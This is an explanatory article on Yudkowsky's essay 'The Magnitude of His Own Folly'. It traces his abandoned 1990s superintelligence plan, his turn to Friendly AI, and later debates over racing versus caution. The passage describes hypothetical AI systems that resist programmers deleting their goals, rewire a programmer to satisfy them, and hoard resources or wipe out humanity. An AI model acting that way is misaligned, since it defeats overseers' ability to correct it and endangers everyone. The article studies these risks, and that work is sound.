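# Yudkowsky's "The Magnitude of His Own Folly" and the early AI plan he gave up

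## What plan did Yudkowsky give up, and why had he thought it right?

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* is a short autobiographical essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He published it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 30 September 2008, as the tenth of twelve posts in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a series about his past errors. He recounts realizing in late 2002 that the AI projects he had proposed in the 1990s, so far as they were coherent at all, would have killed everyone if they had worked. He concludes that having good reasons to take a risk does not reduce it, and that nobody should go ahead with such a machine before knowing that it is safe.

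Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in almost every field. "Singularity" is a looser word. In *Technological Singularity*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) foresaw technology creating "entities with greater-than-human intelligence" and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. Yudkowsky took the word from Vinge and used it for the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, after which older models of the future stop working. In later writing he often prefers "intelligence explosion", which he credits to the statistician I. J. Good. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI built so that its goals stay good for humanity as it grows more capable. Most people now call the problem of building such an AI "alignment".

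In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky writes about his younger selves in the third person and tags them by year. Eliezer1996 encounters the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Eliezer1997 builds the argument for causing one. The tags mark sets of opinions more than dates. For example, the essay refers to "Eliezer1997's AI proposals", but he published his first long design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in 1998, and the strategy that went with it came later.

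### Any superintelligence, as soon as possible

The goal itself goes back to 18 November 1996, when Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced a web essay called *Staring into the Singularity* to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. In the announcement, Yudkowsky (1996), *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, he promises readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which is "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

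Twelve years later, in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky described his strategy of 1996 to 2000 in similar terms. He had wanted any superintelligence, by any method that looked as if it might work, such as a mix of small program fragments, improvised rules of thumb, evolutionary programming (which breeds programs by variation and selection) or open-source development. Ideally, a "Manhattan Project" would have tried every approach at once. He says Friendly AI played no part in his thinking.

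Yudkowsky (1999) set out a more orderly plan in *The Plan to Singularity*. He sent version 1.0 to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The goal was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so he wanted volunteers to develop the core architecture, Aicore, in the open, as they had developed Linux. Companies would adopt it for the mundane purpose of making software cheaper and more reliable. An industry would grow around it, as one had grown around the Web, and a final seed AI project, running on rented supercomputers, would use the resulting improvements.

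The first version of Aicore was to include codelets, learned heuristics and evolutionary design, so most of the ingredients on the 2008 list appear in the plan, though inside a single architecture. The Manhattan Project also appears, in a quip Yudkowsky quoted from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan projects. Yudkowsky hoped that 0.3 of a Manhattan project plus one visionary, himself, might now be enough. He guessed that two programmers could start on about $100,000, with $300,000 available to carry the work through three years.

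Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, the prospect of machines that build things molecule by molecule. He considered it the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, chiefly through war with nanotechnological weapons. He gave it even odds of arriving by 2010, and at the current rate of progress he expected AI about ten years later, around 2020. He therefore aimed to finish the whole project by 2010, and preferably by 2005, using the open-source effort and the industry to speed up the work. If governments tried to restrict AI, he was ready to move the work to Australia or China, or underground. If nanotechnology came first anyway, he wanted stations in space where some people could survive, because he expected the survivors to write an AI eventually.

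Yudkowsky's plan defined failure as any event that destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System and so permanently prevents the Singularity. He added that most of his readers would want to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, and that a war with billions of deaths would be at least a partial failure. Read literally, though, his definition of outright failure does not cover a Singularity that kills every human, because a superintelligence is itself intelligent life.

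He soon gave up parts of the plan for reasons unrelated to that gap. In a note added after the institute was founded in July 2000, he declared much of the document obsolete, including the open-source method and perhaps the industry. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought a private team might build one with fewer resources.

### The argument from the meaning of life

Yudkowsky assumed that a superintelligence would be good, and in *My Childhood Death Spiral* he traces the belief to his teens. He had worked out his own code of ethics by thinking, so it seemed obvious to him that greater intelligence would lead to better ethics, and that superintelligence would imply "supermorality". When people objected that being clever has nothing to do with being good, he set out to prove his case.

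Yudkowsky gave an early version in a message of 3 December 1996, *Re: Singularity-worship*. He observed that most goals serve other goals. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, for example, and gets the tissue to stop an itch. The chain ends in goals that come from evolution or upbringing and have no justification of their own. He defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that would justify itself, much as a First Cause needs no earlier cause. He reasoned that such a goal would hold for every mind, and that any mind that questioned all its goals would come to look for it, including superintelligences, which he called "Powers". Since he could not find the Meaning himself, he adopted the interim goal of finding it through the Singularity.

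Yudkowsky gave the fuller version, which follows, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and attributed it to Eliezer1997. He rebuilt it from memory in 2008 and warned that he did not trust the result.

1. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning.
2. If it has none, every outcome has a utility of zero. (Utility here is the score that an agent gives an outcome; expected utility is the average of the scores, weighted by probability.) A case in which everything scores zero cannot favour one action over another, so it drops out, and one may act as if life were known to have a meaning.
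3. Humans are still arguing about what the meaning is, so the problem is probably too hard for them. A superintelligence is needed to solve it.
4. Perhaps no logical justification exists for preferring anything to anything else. Then building a superintelligence is no worse than any other act, and this case drops out too.
5. Someone may object that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Either that would be the right thing to do, or there is no right thing to do, in which case the objection has no force.

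So one should build it. Documents from the time contain the main steps of this argument. The 1996 message already comes close to step 5. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that if human lives have objective meaning, the Powers will know it, and that if they have none, he did not, ethically speaking, care whether the Powers ground people up for atoms. Step 2 appears in Yudkowsky (1998), *Singularity Analysis*, where he rated it moderately probable that life is meaningless, then set the possibility aside because it "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations".

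Some invented numbers show how the reasoning works and where it breaks.

| Case | Probability | Build | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life has a meaning that any sufficiently intelligent mind will find and follow | p | 10 | 5 |
| Nothing matters | the remainder | 0 | 0 |
| Things matter to humans, but no argument compels an arbitrary mind to care about them | q | −100 | 5 |

Eliezer1997 reasoned as if q were zero. Building then has an expected utility of 10p and waiting has 5p, so building is the better choice whenever p is above zero, even for someone almost sure that life is meaningless.

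With the bottom row included, building is worth 10p − 100q and waiting is worth 5p + 5q. Building now is better only if 5p is greater than 105q, or q is below p/21. If p is 42%, a q of 2% cancels the advantage. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the limit falls to p/201, or about 0.2% for the same p. The conclusion had held at any odds, but now it depends on q, which the argument gave no way to estimate.

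### Utility as a substance, "should" as a force

Yudkowsky's own diagnosis in 2008 has two main parts, and the smaller concerns the number zero. He had pictured utility as "a sort of stuff" that outcomes contain, so that a meaningless world was a world with none of it. But a utility function only represents preferences. Adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the agent's choices unchanged. The "nothing matters" row would still cancel out with 100 in both columns instead of 0, because the columns would still match. A utility of zero is therefore not a special empty state that the word "meaningless" could refer to.

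Fixing this confusion alone would not have been enough to refute the plan, because the more serious mistake was in his idea of "should". He thought of it as an abstract force, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. Without noticing, he had assumed that whatever reasoning could move an arbitrary mind to act was the same thing that humans mean by "right". On that assumption, the case in the bottom row of the table is impossible, and the dilemma in step 5 looks complete. But the dilemma leaves out the possibility that wiping out humanity is wrong, in the ordinary human sense, and a superintelligence does it anyway.

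Yudkowsky knew the standard objection that pure logic never yields an "ought", since an "ought" can only follow from another "ought". He answered that the same reasoning would show that nothing exists, because every real thing must come from another real thing, so the reasoning must be wrong even if no human could say why. He grouped morality with consciousness and existence as three "hard problems", probably linked and probably beyond human concepts, and saw their difficulty as another reason to build a mind that could solve them.

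In 1998, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that superintelligences would end up with "essentially arbitrary goals", perhaps ones that humans had programmed into them. He listed it as the sixteenth and last item in a list in *Singularity Analysis*, called it "very slightly plausible", and warned that trying to bring it about would be incredibly dangerous. He thought it unlikely because he believed that "questions of morality are questions of truth", so a mind would lose its arbitrary goals as it grew smarter and keep its rational ones. He gave an 85% chance that rational goals were certain to win beyond some level of intelligence, and thought they were nearly certain to win even if no such level existed.

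Suppose "nearly certain" means 99%. Then arbitrary goals survive in about 0.15% of cases (15% times 1%), and with the table's scores, building still scores higher whenever p is above roughly 3%. So showing him the extra row would not have been enough to change his mind. He more or less had a number for it already, which came from the same picture of morality as the rest of his argument. That picture also made him wary of the remedy he later adopted. In 1996 he had called it a bad idea to "screw around with Laws of Robotics", the protective rules in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, because they might backfire.

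In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky is hardest on the standard of proof he had allowed himself. Once he had satisfied himself that he could ignore the meaningless case, he saw no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" rigorously. He was good at finding flaws in other people's arguments but did not look for them in his own. He also believed nanotechnological weapons were coming, so he thought he had to act on his best guess. He now holds that a vague idea can be a step in one's thinking, but that nobody should build a superintelligence on one.

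### What he expected to happen to humanity

In December 1996 Yudkowsky expected a happy ending. He wrote that the Powers would be ethical "and they won't knock us off". By 1998 he had stopped counting on it. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians list on 7 September that he was still sure the Powers would be ethical but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms", since simple efficiency might require it. He was willing to accept that the only reward for his work would be a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for the whole human race.

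He gave reasons for going on regardless. All earlier generations had died, and humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years. Some generation would have to face the choice between Singularity and extinction, so there was little point in putting it off. He asked whether it was so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater". In the message, he named three open questions: whether life has meaning, whether human life in particular has meaning, and whether people will be upgraded or die. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" as the probabilities varied between 0% and 90%.

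*Singularity Analysis*, from the same year, is no more reassuring. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's prospects depended on whether superintelligences would need atoms, whether they would consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, said the arguments changed from month to month, and concluded that he did not have "the vaguest idea". He also admitted that he had called the Powers ethical without knowing what the word meant, and that the ultimate good might turn out to involve breaking humanity down for its atoms.

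These texts are hard to reconcile with the memoirs. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that his early attitudes had rested on the assumption that any movement toward superintelligence was "a pure good without a hint of danger". That misdescribes what he thought might happen to people, since in 1998 he discussed the death of everyone quite calmly. It is much more accurate about what he thought the result would be worth. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave humanity the role of becoming or creating its successors, and on that view a superintelligence that replaced its makers could still be a success. He gave almost no weight to the possibility that it would kill everyone in pursuit of a worthless goal.

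## What changed his mind between 2000 and 2002?

Yudkowsky came to take that possibility seriously in stages, and his first reason had little to do with fear of extinction. On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and Brian provided the start-up money. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky recalls that in 2000 he still thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was. He was especially pleased that if a superintelligence would do what was right, nobody on Earth had a legitimate reason to fight over who built it, and he found the idea of such a fight unbearably stupid.

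Then he wondered whether some people might want an AI to do particular things, such as not kill them, even if life is meaningless. By his own argument, he could easily dismiss those wishes, because if nothing is right, then respecting people's wishes isn't right either. But he noticed that people with such wishes had a motive to oppose his project now and back one that promised to respect them. So there was a conflict after all, and it could get in the way even if life did have a meaning. He also thought of Atkins, who was paying for the work and would probably prefer not to die, whether or not life had a meaning. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps out of altruism should actually be doing what he thinks he is doing. He ruled out keeping quiet because he lived by the rule that he should always be ready to have his thoughts broadcast to the world.

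So he began designing a fallback morality, in case superintelligences did not derive their motives from pure logic. He thought this was a minor fix to a sound theory. But for the first time he had to work out what a programmer would put into the machine, without relying on a mysterious rightness that the machine would discover. He credits his later progress to this practice and says that his reasons for starting "don't matter at all".

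### What *Creating Friendly AI* proposed

Within a year the fallback had grown into a nearly book-length design. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, dated 15 June, Yudkowsky (2001) split the problem into three parts. An AI must make particular decisions well ("content"), be able to learn what a good decision is ("acquisition"), and want to learn it ("structure"). He thought only the last was unique to Friendly AI. He considered programmer error nearly certain, so he wanted an AI that would help people correct such errors.

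He used a simple case to show why this is difficult. Suppose an AI has three ultimate goals and treats them as correct by definition, and its programmers want to delete the third. Its future self will work toward all three goals if it refuses, but only two if it agrees. Refusing is better by the AI's current goals, so it resists.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to store the AI's goals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is, each with a probability, so that the programmers' statements count as evidence. In his example, an AI is 90% sure that an action is Friendly. Out of 100,000 imagined cases, the programmer objects in 9,000 where the action is bad and in 9 where it is fine. An objection therefore raises the probability that the action is bad from 10% to 99.9% (9,000 divided by 9,009). Such an AI has its own reason to accept correction, because correction brings it closer to its real goal.

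He knew that probabilities alone would not be enough. In a carelessly built system, the real goal would be whatever event changes the probabilities. He illustrated such failures with a series of dialogues. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it starts turning the universe into copies of him. A patched version tries to make the programmer satisfied with its goals and proposes to rewire his brain. Only the last version stops to ask what the programmer meant.

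So Yudkowsky was already describing disasters in some detail in 2001. He also wrote that most forms of unFriendly AI would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "Bang", a sudden disaster in which intelligent life from Earth goes extinct. That claim is stronger than his later account in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, where he says he had recommended Friendly AI "just to be sure" and did not think he knew whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within reach into paperclips.

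### Why he did not stop in 2001

Looking back in 2008, Yudkowsky thought he should have stopped at this point and rethought every plan that assumed AI could not be dangerous. He calls this "halt, melt, and catch fire". He gave up the open-source project but changed little else. He still planned to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money, and he still thought openness was good and secrecy was bad.

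The documents support his account here. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued at length against regulation and "relinquishment", Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up certain dangerous technologies. He thought a ban would leave AI to whichever states or factions ignored the ban. He recommended speeding up the technology one prefers, and said the institute was doing so with its Friendly AI project. Five weeks later, according to Timelines, the institute announced that it had begun developing Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI. It cancelled Flare in 2003.

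Yudkowsky had a serious argument for pressing on. He wrote that people who panic about one risk may run into a larger one. They may prefer a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk of extinction, with a supposed 5% chance of escaping all risk, to a definite 20% risk of extinction. The first option carries an overall risk of 85.5%, so preferring it is a bad mistake. But the argument supports building an AI only if building one really is the smaller risk, and he had no way to measure that.

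Yudkowsky says he carried on because he never had to admit one large error. Friendly AI began as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". Having this plan helped him question the 1997 argument without feeling that everything was lost. But it also let him concede a 10% chance of having been wrong, then 20%, and repair his reasons each time while keeping the basic plan. He suspects that people have an instinct to preserve their strategies, to avoid wasting effort on constant changes of direction, and another to defend positions they have taken in public.

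The invented scores from the earlier table show what such a repair can hide. Suppose there is a 90% chance that some meaning exists that any sufficiently intelligent mind will follow, and a 10% chance that things matter to humans but no argument compels an arbitrary mind to care. Building then scores 9 − 10 = −1 and waiting scores 5, so the first small concession should already have ended the plan. If a fallback turns the loss of 100 into a gain of 10 whenever it works, building beats waiting as long as the fallback works more than about 55% of the time. On these numbers, the whole plan depends on confidence in a design that nobody has tried, though it feels as if only a tenth of it does.

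### The third example

In April 2002, Yudkowsky put a draft book chapter online. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divided intelligence into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He had also been thinking about how natural selection produced the human mind. Selection and human thought seemed to him like opposites, because selection is blind and tries everything out in reality, whereas a person can look ahead and run a simulation.

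Emil Gilliam pointed out that Yudkowsky's view of AI looked much like his view of human intelligence, and asked whether he was staying too close to the human model. Yudkowsky answered that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" was probably too difficult for human engineers, who would not understand it while building it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he calls this answer an excuse and writes that people who do not understand flight suppose that a flying machine needs feathers.

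He says, with some embarrassment, that a science fiction story he was trying to write broke the attachment. Its plot involved something like an "Outcome Pump", a device that forces a particular result to occur. The device is a physical effect that works across time, and it does not think and did not evolve. If C is bound to happen, then B, which leads to C, is bound to happen first, and so is A, which leads to B. The events would look planned, though nobody had planned them.

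With two examples, he had seen a contrast. When he had a third, he looked for what they had in common. Human intelligence, natural selection and the device in the story each squeeze the future "into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimization process. For example, hardly any of the possible arrangements of a heap of metal keep time, but a watchmaker reliably produces one that does.

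AI researchers already defined intelligence as achieving goals, which sounds much the same. Yudkowsky answers that the word "goal" makes people imagine somebody who wants something, and who might wonder whether the goal is wise or realize that the programmers meant something else. Nobody expects this of an Outcome Pump, which would bring about whatever outcome it was set to produce, whether a cure or a massacre.

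He could now picture an AI in the same way. It takes in sensory information, uses a model to link possible actions to possible outcomes, scores the outcomes with a utility function, and sends out instructions for the best-scoring action. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer toward a different future. Better predictions make the steering more effective, but they don't change how the function scores outcomes, so the 1997 argument fails.

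Yudkowsky had part of this picture before 2002. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a thermostat as steering a room toward a small region of its possible states. The new parts seem to have been the idea's generality and his willingness to apply it to the superintelligence he had trusted.

A commenter called Roko objected to the 2008 post that not every mind is an optimization process of this kind. He said that his own was not, and that he had seen no evidence that minds tend to become optimizers as they modify themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximize expected utility, but stood by the insight. His case against the old plan survives this concession, because the plan required every superintelligence to turn out good, and one possible design that is both powerful and indifferent is enough to refute that. Roko's objection matters more to the question of how likely people are to build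 such a design.

### Tools with no use

Yudkowsky then concluded that his 1997 goal system would definitely have wiped out the human species, and pointlessly. So far as the design was coherent, it would have converted everything it could ever reach into generic tools, which he describes as "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

He does not spell out the steps, but one can reconstruct them from the interim goal he had given himself in 1996. The AI was to find a goal that justified itself and then serve it. Suppose it has three equally likely candidates, and a unit of energy produces one unit of value if spent on the right one. Spending the energy now, on a guess, produces a third of a unit on average, while storing it until the AI knows the right goal produces a full unit. So the AI stores the energy. It also gathers matter and computing power, because they are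 useful for almost any goal.

In this design, keeping humans alive is only one candidate goal among many, and their atoms would be useful for nearly all the others. The AI would collect resources until it found the right goal, then use them to pursue it. But if no goal justifies itself to every possible mind, the AI would keep searching and collecting forever.

### The problem of dates

Sources disagree about the institute's original goal. Timelines gives its mission at founding as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", but MIRI (2024), in an update on its mission and strategy, described the goal as reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality.

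The first wording comes from Form 990, an annual return that American charities file after the year it covers, so it may have been written after July 2000. Even if it wasn't, both accounts could be true, because Yudkowsky remembers Friendly AI at this stage as a kind of insurance, which he could have wanted while expecting never to need it. The word "Friendly" in the mission is therefore weak evidence that he had given up the old argument.

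Sources also disagree about when the change was complete. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates his realization to late 2002. MIRI dates its shift to the alignment problem to "around 2003", which is consistent with his account, since an organization may take some months to follow its founder. But a commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* recalled that the change had mostly happened about a year earlier, and remembered feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. The commenter may have been remembering Yudkowsky's first work on safety more than the insight about optimization. Yudkowsky admits in the same post that he is not sure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once.

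His messages from the time narrow the range of possible dates. On 9 December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see research organizations work on enhancing human intelligence, if someone would provide at least $100 million a year. He added that humanity was not attentive enough for this to happen, and that Moore's Law, the steady growth of computing power, "goes on ticking". A reader quoted the message in a comment on the 2008 essay and asked whether he wrote it before or after the realization. The message could have come before or after. Its concern about Moore's Law sounds like his earlier thinking, and he had already considered human enhancement before he specialized in AI.

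Yudkowsky's new outlook was plain by 10 May 2003, when he replied to the critic Bill Hibbard on the SL4 and AGI mailing lists. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the problem is "people doing it by accident". He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" and said that a working theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, sensory information available to the AI, and computations it knows how to perform. The institute had published guidelines on Friendly AI in June 2001, but he now said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them from scratch.

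These documents place the change between June 2001 and May 2003. Late 2002 fits, but the more exact date rests on Yudkowsky's memory.

### The standard he worked to by 2004

On 29 December 2004, nearly four years before the memoirs, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that he had once been wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He was answering Justin Corwin, who had written about the economic value of AI and expected early designs to be faulty and poorly optimized. Yudkowsky said he used to think like that, before he understood that Friendly AI had to be "done deliberately rather than by accident".

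He now planned to use only algorithms "where I understood why they worked", and to develop a complete theoretical framework that everything would fit into. He would also avoid "probabilistic self-modification", which presumably means letting an AI rewrite itself when each change is probably, but not certainly, sound. These small risks add up. If each change has a 99.9% chance of leaving the AI's goals intact, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 independent changes.

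Yudkowsky had also stopped saying that a superintelligence is beyond all human prediction. If he ever set a Friendly AI in motion, he wrote, it would be because he had made a very strong prediction about its effects. He missed the days when he thought he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem", and said that Friendly AI was harder than AI because he had to give this up.

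## What does the essay argue, and how well does it stand up?

Yudkowsky had told the story of the optimization insight earlier in the series, so *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* is mostly about what a person should do after finding an error that large. It opens with a would-be AGI builder who had been very impressed with evolutionary algorithms. Yudkowsky more or less persuaded him that finding the right fitness measure for such an algorithm would not make an AI safe, and the man lamented that his carelessness had almost destroyed the world.

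Yudkowsky considers this reaction a trap. Someone who announces that he nearly destroyed the world is still claiming to be important, when his ego "ought to be taking a major punch to the stomach". He also rejects the reassurance that he never came close because he had no code ready to run. He compares what he had proposed and intended to do to building a gun, loading it, putting it to his head and pulling the trigger.

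Yudkowsky's early plan was harmless. Nothing in his proposals from 1998 to 2001 suggests that he could have built a superintelligence, and he says himself that they were only partly coherent. But the same reasoning would have been fatal if someone with a working design had followed it, and he wanted to correct the reasoning. He saw that for six years he had not been updating, by which he means changing his plans and actions. So he decided to "halt, melt, and catch fire" and to admit that he did not yet know how to build an AGI.

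### "I'm not ready to write code"

Yudkowsky wrote that it was terribly difficult in the AGI field to say you weren't ready to write code. Both researchers and the public wanted to see code, or at least a team that would start coding once it had money. Someone who admitted he wasn't ready lost status at once, because nothing seemed to distinguish him from the six billion other people who didn't know how to build an AGI. Yudkowsky thought the field had no recognized position between knowing how to build one and settling for narrow AI (systems for particular tasks). He challenged readers to name anyone else who intended to build an AGI, could say what they didn't yet know, and was working on that.

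Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher working on a project called OpenCogPrime, commented under Yudkowsky's essay that trying to understand the issues before writing code is theoretical AI research, which a fair share of academics do. He thought only Yudkowsky's motives were a little unusual. Yudkowsky replied that the theorists no longer expected to code an AGI at the end of their work. Goertzel did not meet the challenge, because he named a field rather than a person, but he did show that the activity was respectable.

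Other commenters thought Yudkowsky could not succeed this way. One compared him to a man who spends his whole life thinking about the Great American Novel before writing a word of it. Nick Tarleton replied that this sounds more sensible if a bad novel could destroy the world. A commenter called haig had a better objection. He could not imagine writing even trivial software without prototypes, and asked why Yudkowsky didn't build one component, such as a machine vision module, to show that his approach could work. A vision module would not kill anyone, and although the essay makes a strong argument against switching on an AGI that nobody understands, it makes hardly any against small experiments along the way.

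### Being the best project is no protection

The deeper reason Yudkowsky gives for not stopping in 2001 is that he had not felt "that Nature was allowed to kill me". He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen and still doesn't wear a seat belt. He did wear his own seat belt, but he thought of the future as indestructible. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he believed that if people survived, the Singularity would come and would be too smart to go wrong. (The later edited text has "intelligence explosion" instead of "Singularity".) His messages of 1998 fit this account. He wrote calmly in them about everyone's death, but as a loss that might come with success.

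Yudkowsky suspects that other AGI researchers are in the same position. They can vividly imagine a rival's name in the headlines, or their own company running out of venture capital, but he doubts that they can imagine saying "Oops" and then hearing six billion bodies fall. He thinks this is why they so readily say that if they delay for the sake of safety, a careless project will get there first. He admits that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. He may be right about them, but an argument can appeal to people for bad reasons and still be correct, so the race argument needs a separate answer.

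The essay argues that a team can be the best of all the candidates and still fail, because the problem is no easier when the other teams are worse. If ten projects have chances of a safe result ranging from 0.1% to 2%, the best of them still has a 98% chance of ending in disaster. The essay also argues that good reasons for taking a risk do not make it smaller. Yudkowsky had built careful arguments for going ahead without full knowledge and claimed to allow for the chance of a fundamental mistake, but he writes that the risk he was prepared to tolerate "would have killed me".

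All this is true, but it doesn't settle what to do. As a commenter called billswift pointed out, a person can take the best available course and still die, and all anyone can do is improve the odds. If waiting is also dangerous, people who had excellent reasons to wait can still die from it.

### Knowing that the ground is safe

Yudkowsky concludes that only one rule could have saved him while he was ignorant: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He says there are many clever arguments for stepping on ground that may hide a landmine, but they sound less clever to someone who has seen the explosion. He had met people who answered his warnings by asking how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery, and he thought they were using their own ignorance as a weapon.

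Yudkowsky's rule of not proceeding until he understands the danger has an advantage over the calculation he relied on in the 1990s, because he can follow it without estimating a probability. The calculation required a probability that he couldn't estimate. As he puts it, people who don't know the rules can't work out the penalty for not knowing them.

But the image of the minefield suggests that standing still is safe. In 1999 Yudkowsky had thought it was dangerous, because he expected nanotechnological war. The commenter Alex U objected that the same reasoning could delay any invention, even the water wheel, until someone proved it harmless. Carl Shulman's comment suggests a limit to this reasoning. If the risk from AI were low enough, one could neglect it and deal with asteroids and other threats to humanity, some of which money can reduce in known ways. The rule therefore still depends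 on a rough estimate of the risk. It makes sense where mines are likely, and Yudkowsky thought they were nearly everywhere.

Samantha Atkins asked whether any human could ever be 100% certain that a design would not destroy humanity. Yudkowsky answered that he was not after a probability of 1. He wanted three things:

- a precise statement of what Friendliness means at the root of the system;
- a mathematical proof, probably with a computer's help, that the AI has this property when it starts, assuming that the chips work as they should;
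- a formal theory of how the AI reasons about changing itself, including the condition it must prove before each change.

Yudkowsky used "precise" to mean tightly constraining what to expect, and he warned that writing a vague idea in logical symbols doesn't necessarily make it clearer. He could imagine surviving an attempt to meet this standard, but not an attempt at anything less. He also thought that a lower standard would not force anyone to think about the problem at all. This second reason is more modest, and it could justify aiming for a proof even if a weaker guarantee turned out to be enough.

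### Would the careful group come too late?

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, thought the strategy was risky. He wrote that people who try to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things, and that solving it will take longer than building the first powerful AGI. A group that insists on solving Friendliness first is therefore unlikely to be the first to build a powerful AGI.

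Yudkowsky replied that the two problems are one, because "Do the right thing" is not a module that engineers can add to a finished machine. He had identified a handful of basic problems that looked automatically fatal, and AGI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He told Legg to set aside rivals and time pressure and look at the difficulty of the problem itself, a "sheer blank wall" that a shortage of time would not lower.

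Legg said this didn't change his point. Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If someone was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, Legg preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety. He wanted to maximize the safety of the first powerful AGI, since that was likely to be the one that mattered.

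An invented example shows what they disagreed about. Suppose a group building AGI can either race or take care. It has a 20% chance of finishing first if it races and a 2% chance if it takes care. An AGI built with care has a 90% chance of being safe. If the group loses, a rival's AGI comes first and has a 1% chance of being safe. If an AGI built in a race has a 10% chance of being safe, then racing gives a 2.8% chance that the first AGI is safe (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01). Taking care also gives about 2.8% (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01).

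| Chance that the racing group's AGI is safe | Humanity survives if the group races | Humanity survives if it takes care |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 2.8% |

If one project is ten times as likely as another to build AI first, it can be about a tenth as likely to make that AI safe and still have the same chance of a good outcome. The dispute therefore depends on how much partial safety work improves the odds of a safe AI. Legg thought it could help a good deal, and Yudkowsky thought it helped hardly at all.

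Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, defended Yudkowsky's view in terms so like his own that Yudkowsky wondered who was "channeling me". Nesov would count a plan known to have even a 1% chance of a good outcome as a design for Friendly AI, and would use it if doom was otherwise 99.9% likely. But he thought that people who hurry have only a hope, not that kind of knowledge. He saw safety as a very small target because human morality is complicated and an AI will not hit on it by accident. He compared the task to finding a 150-bit key. Someone who has 100 bits and finds 10 more at the last minute still needs the other 40. The extra bits improve the odds of guessing the rest about a thousandfold, but only from one in 1.1 quadrillion to one in 1.1 trillion.

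Nesov's comparison to a key assumes the point at issue. A nearly correct key doesn't open a lock, but partial solutions to many engineering problems are useful. The commenter timtyler thought that the future held a range of outcomes, some better than others, with no single threshold for success. Another commenter, homunq, described how partial work might add up. He expected people to build a series of AIs, each a little more capable than the last, and to need a lot of research on stability just to reach human level. They would make many small mistakes and learn from them before they could make a fatal one. Tarleton asked homunq how confident he was that capability would not jump suddenly, and the argument depends on whether it would. Nesov's comparison is fair if the first serious failure leaves no chance to try again.

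Some commenters also saw options besides racing or taking care. One, Kingreaper, suggested that if Yudkowsky finished his theory as someone else was finishing an AGI, they might combine the two. Goertzel similarly thought that after a practical breakthrough the theorists would be well placed to advise on the next steps. Suppose, in the example, that when the careful group loses, it has its theory ready and the winner adopts it one time in ten. If an AGI built with the theory is safe with probability 0.9, the chance of survival if the group takes care rises from 2.8% to about 11.5%. Nesov accepted this route, as long as the winner stopped and let the safety team do the whole job. It would also satisfy Legg, whose slogan was about the first AGI, whoever built it.

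### Would able people stop?

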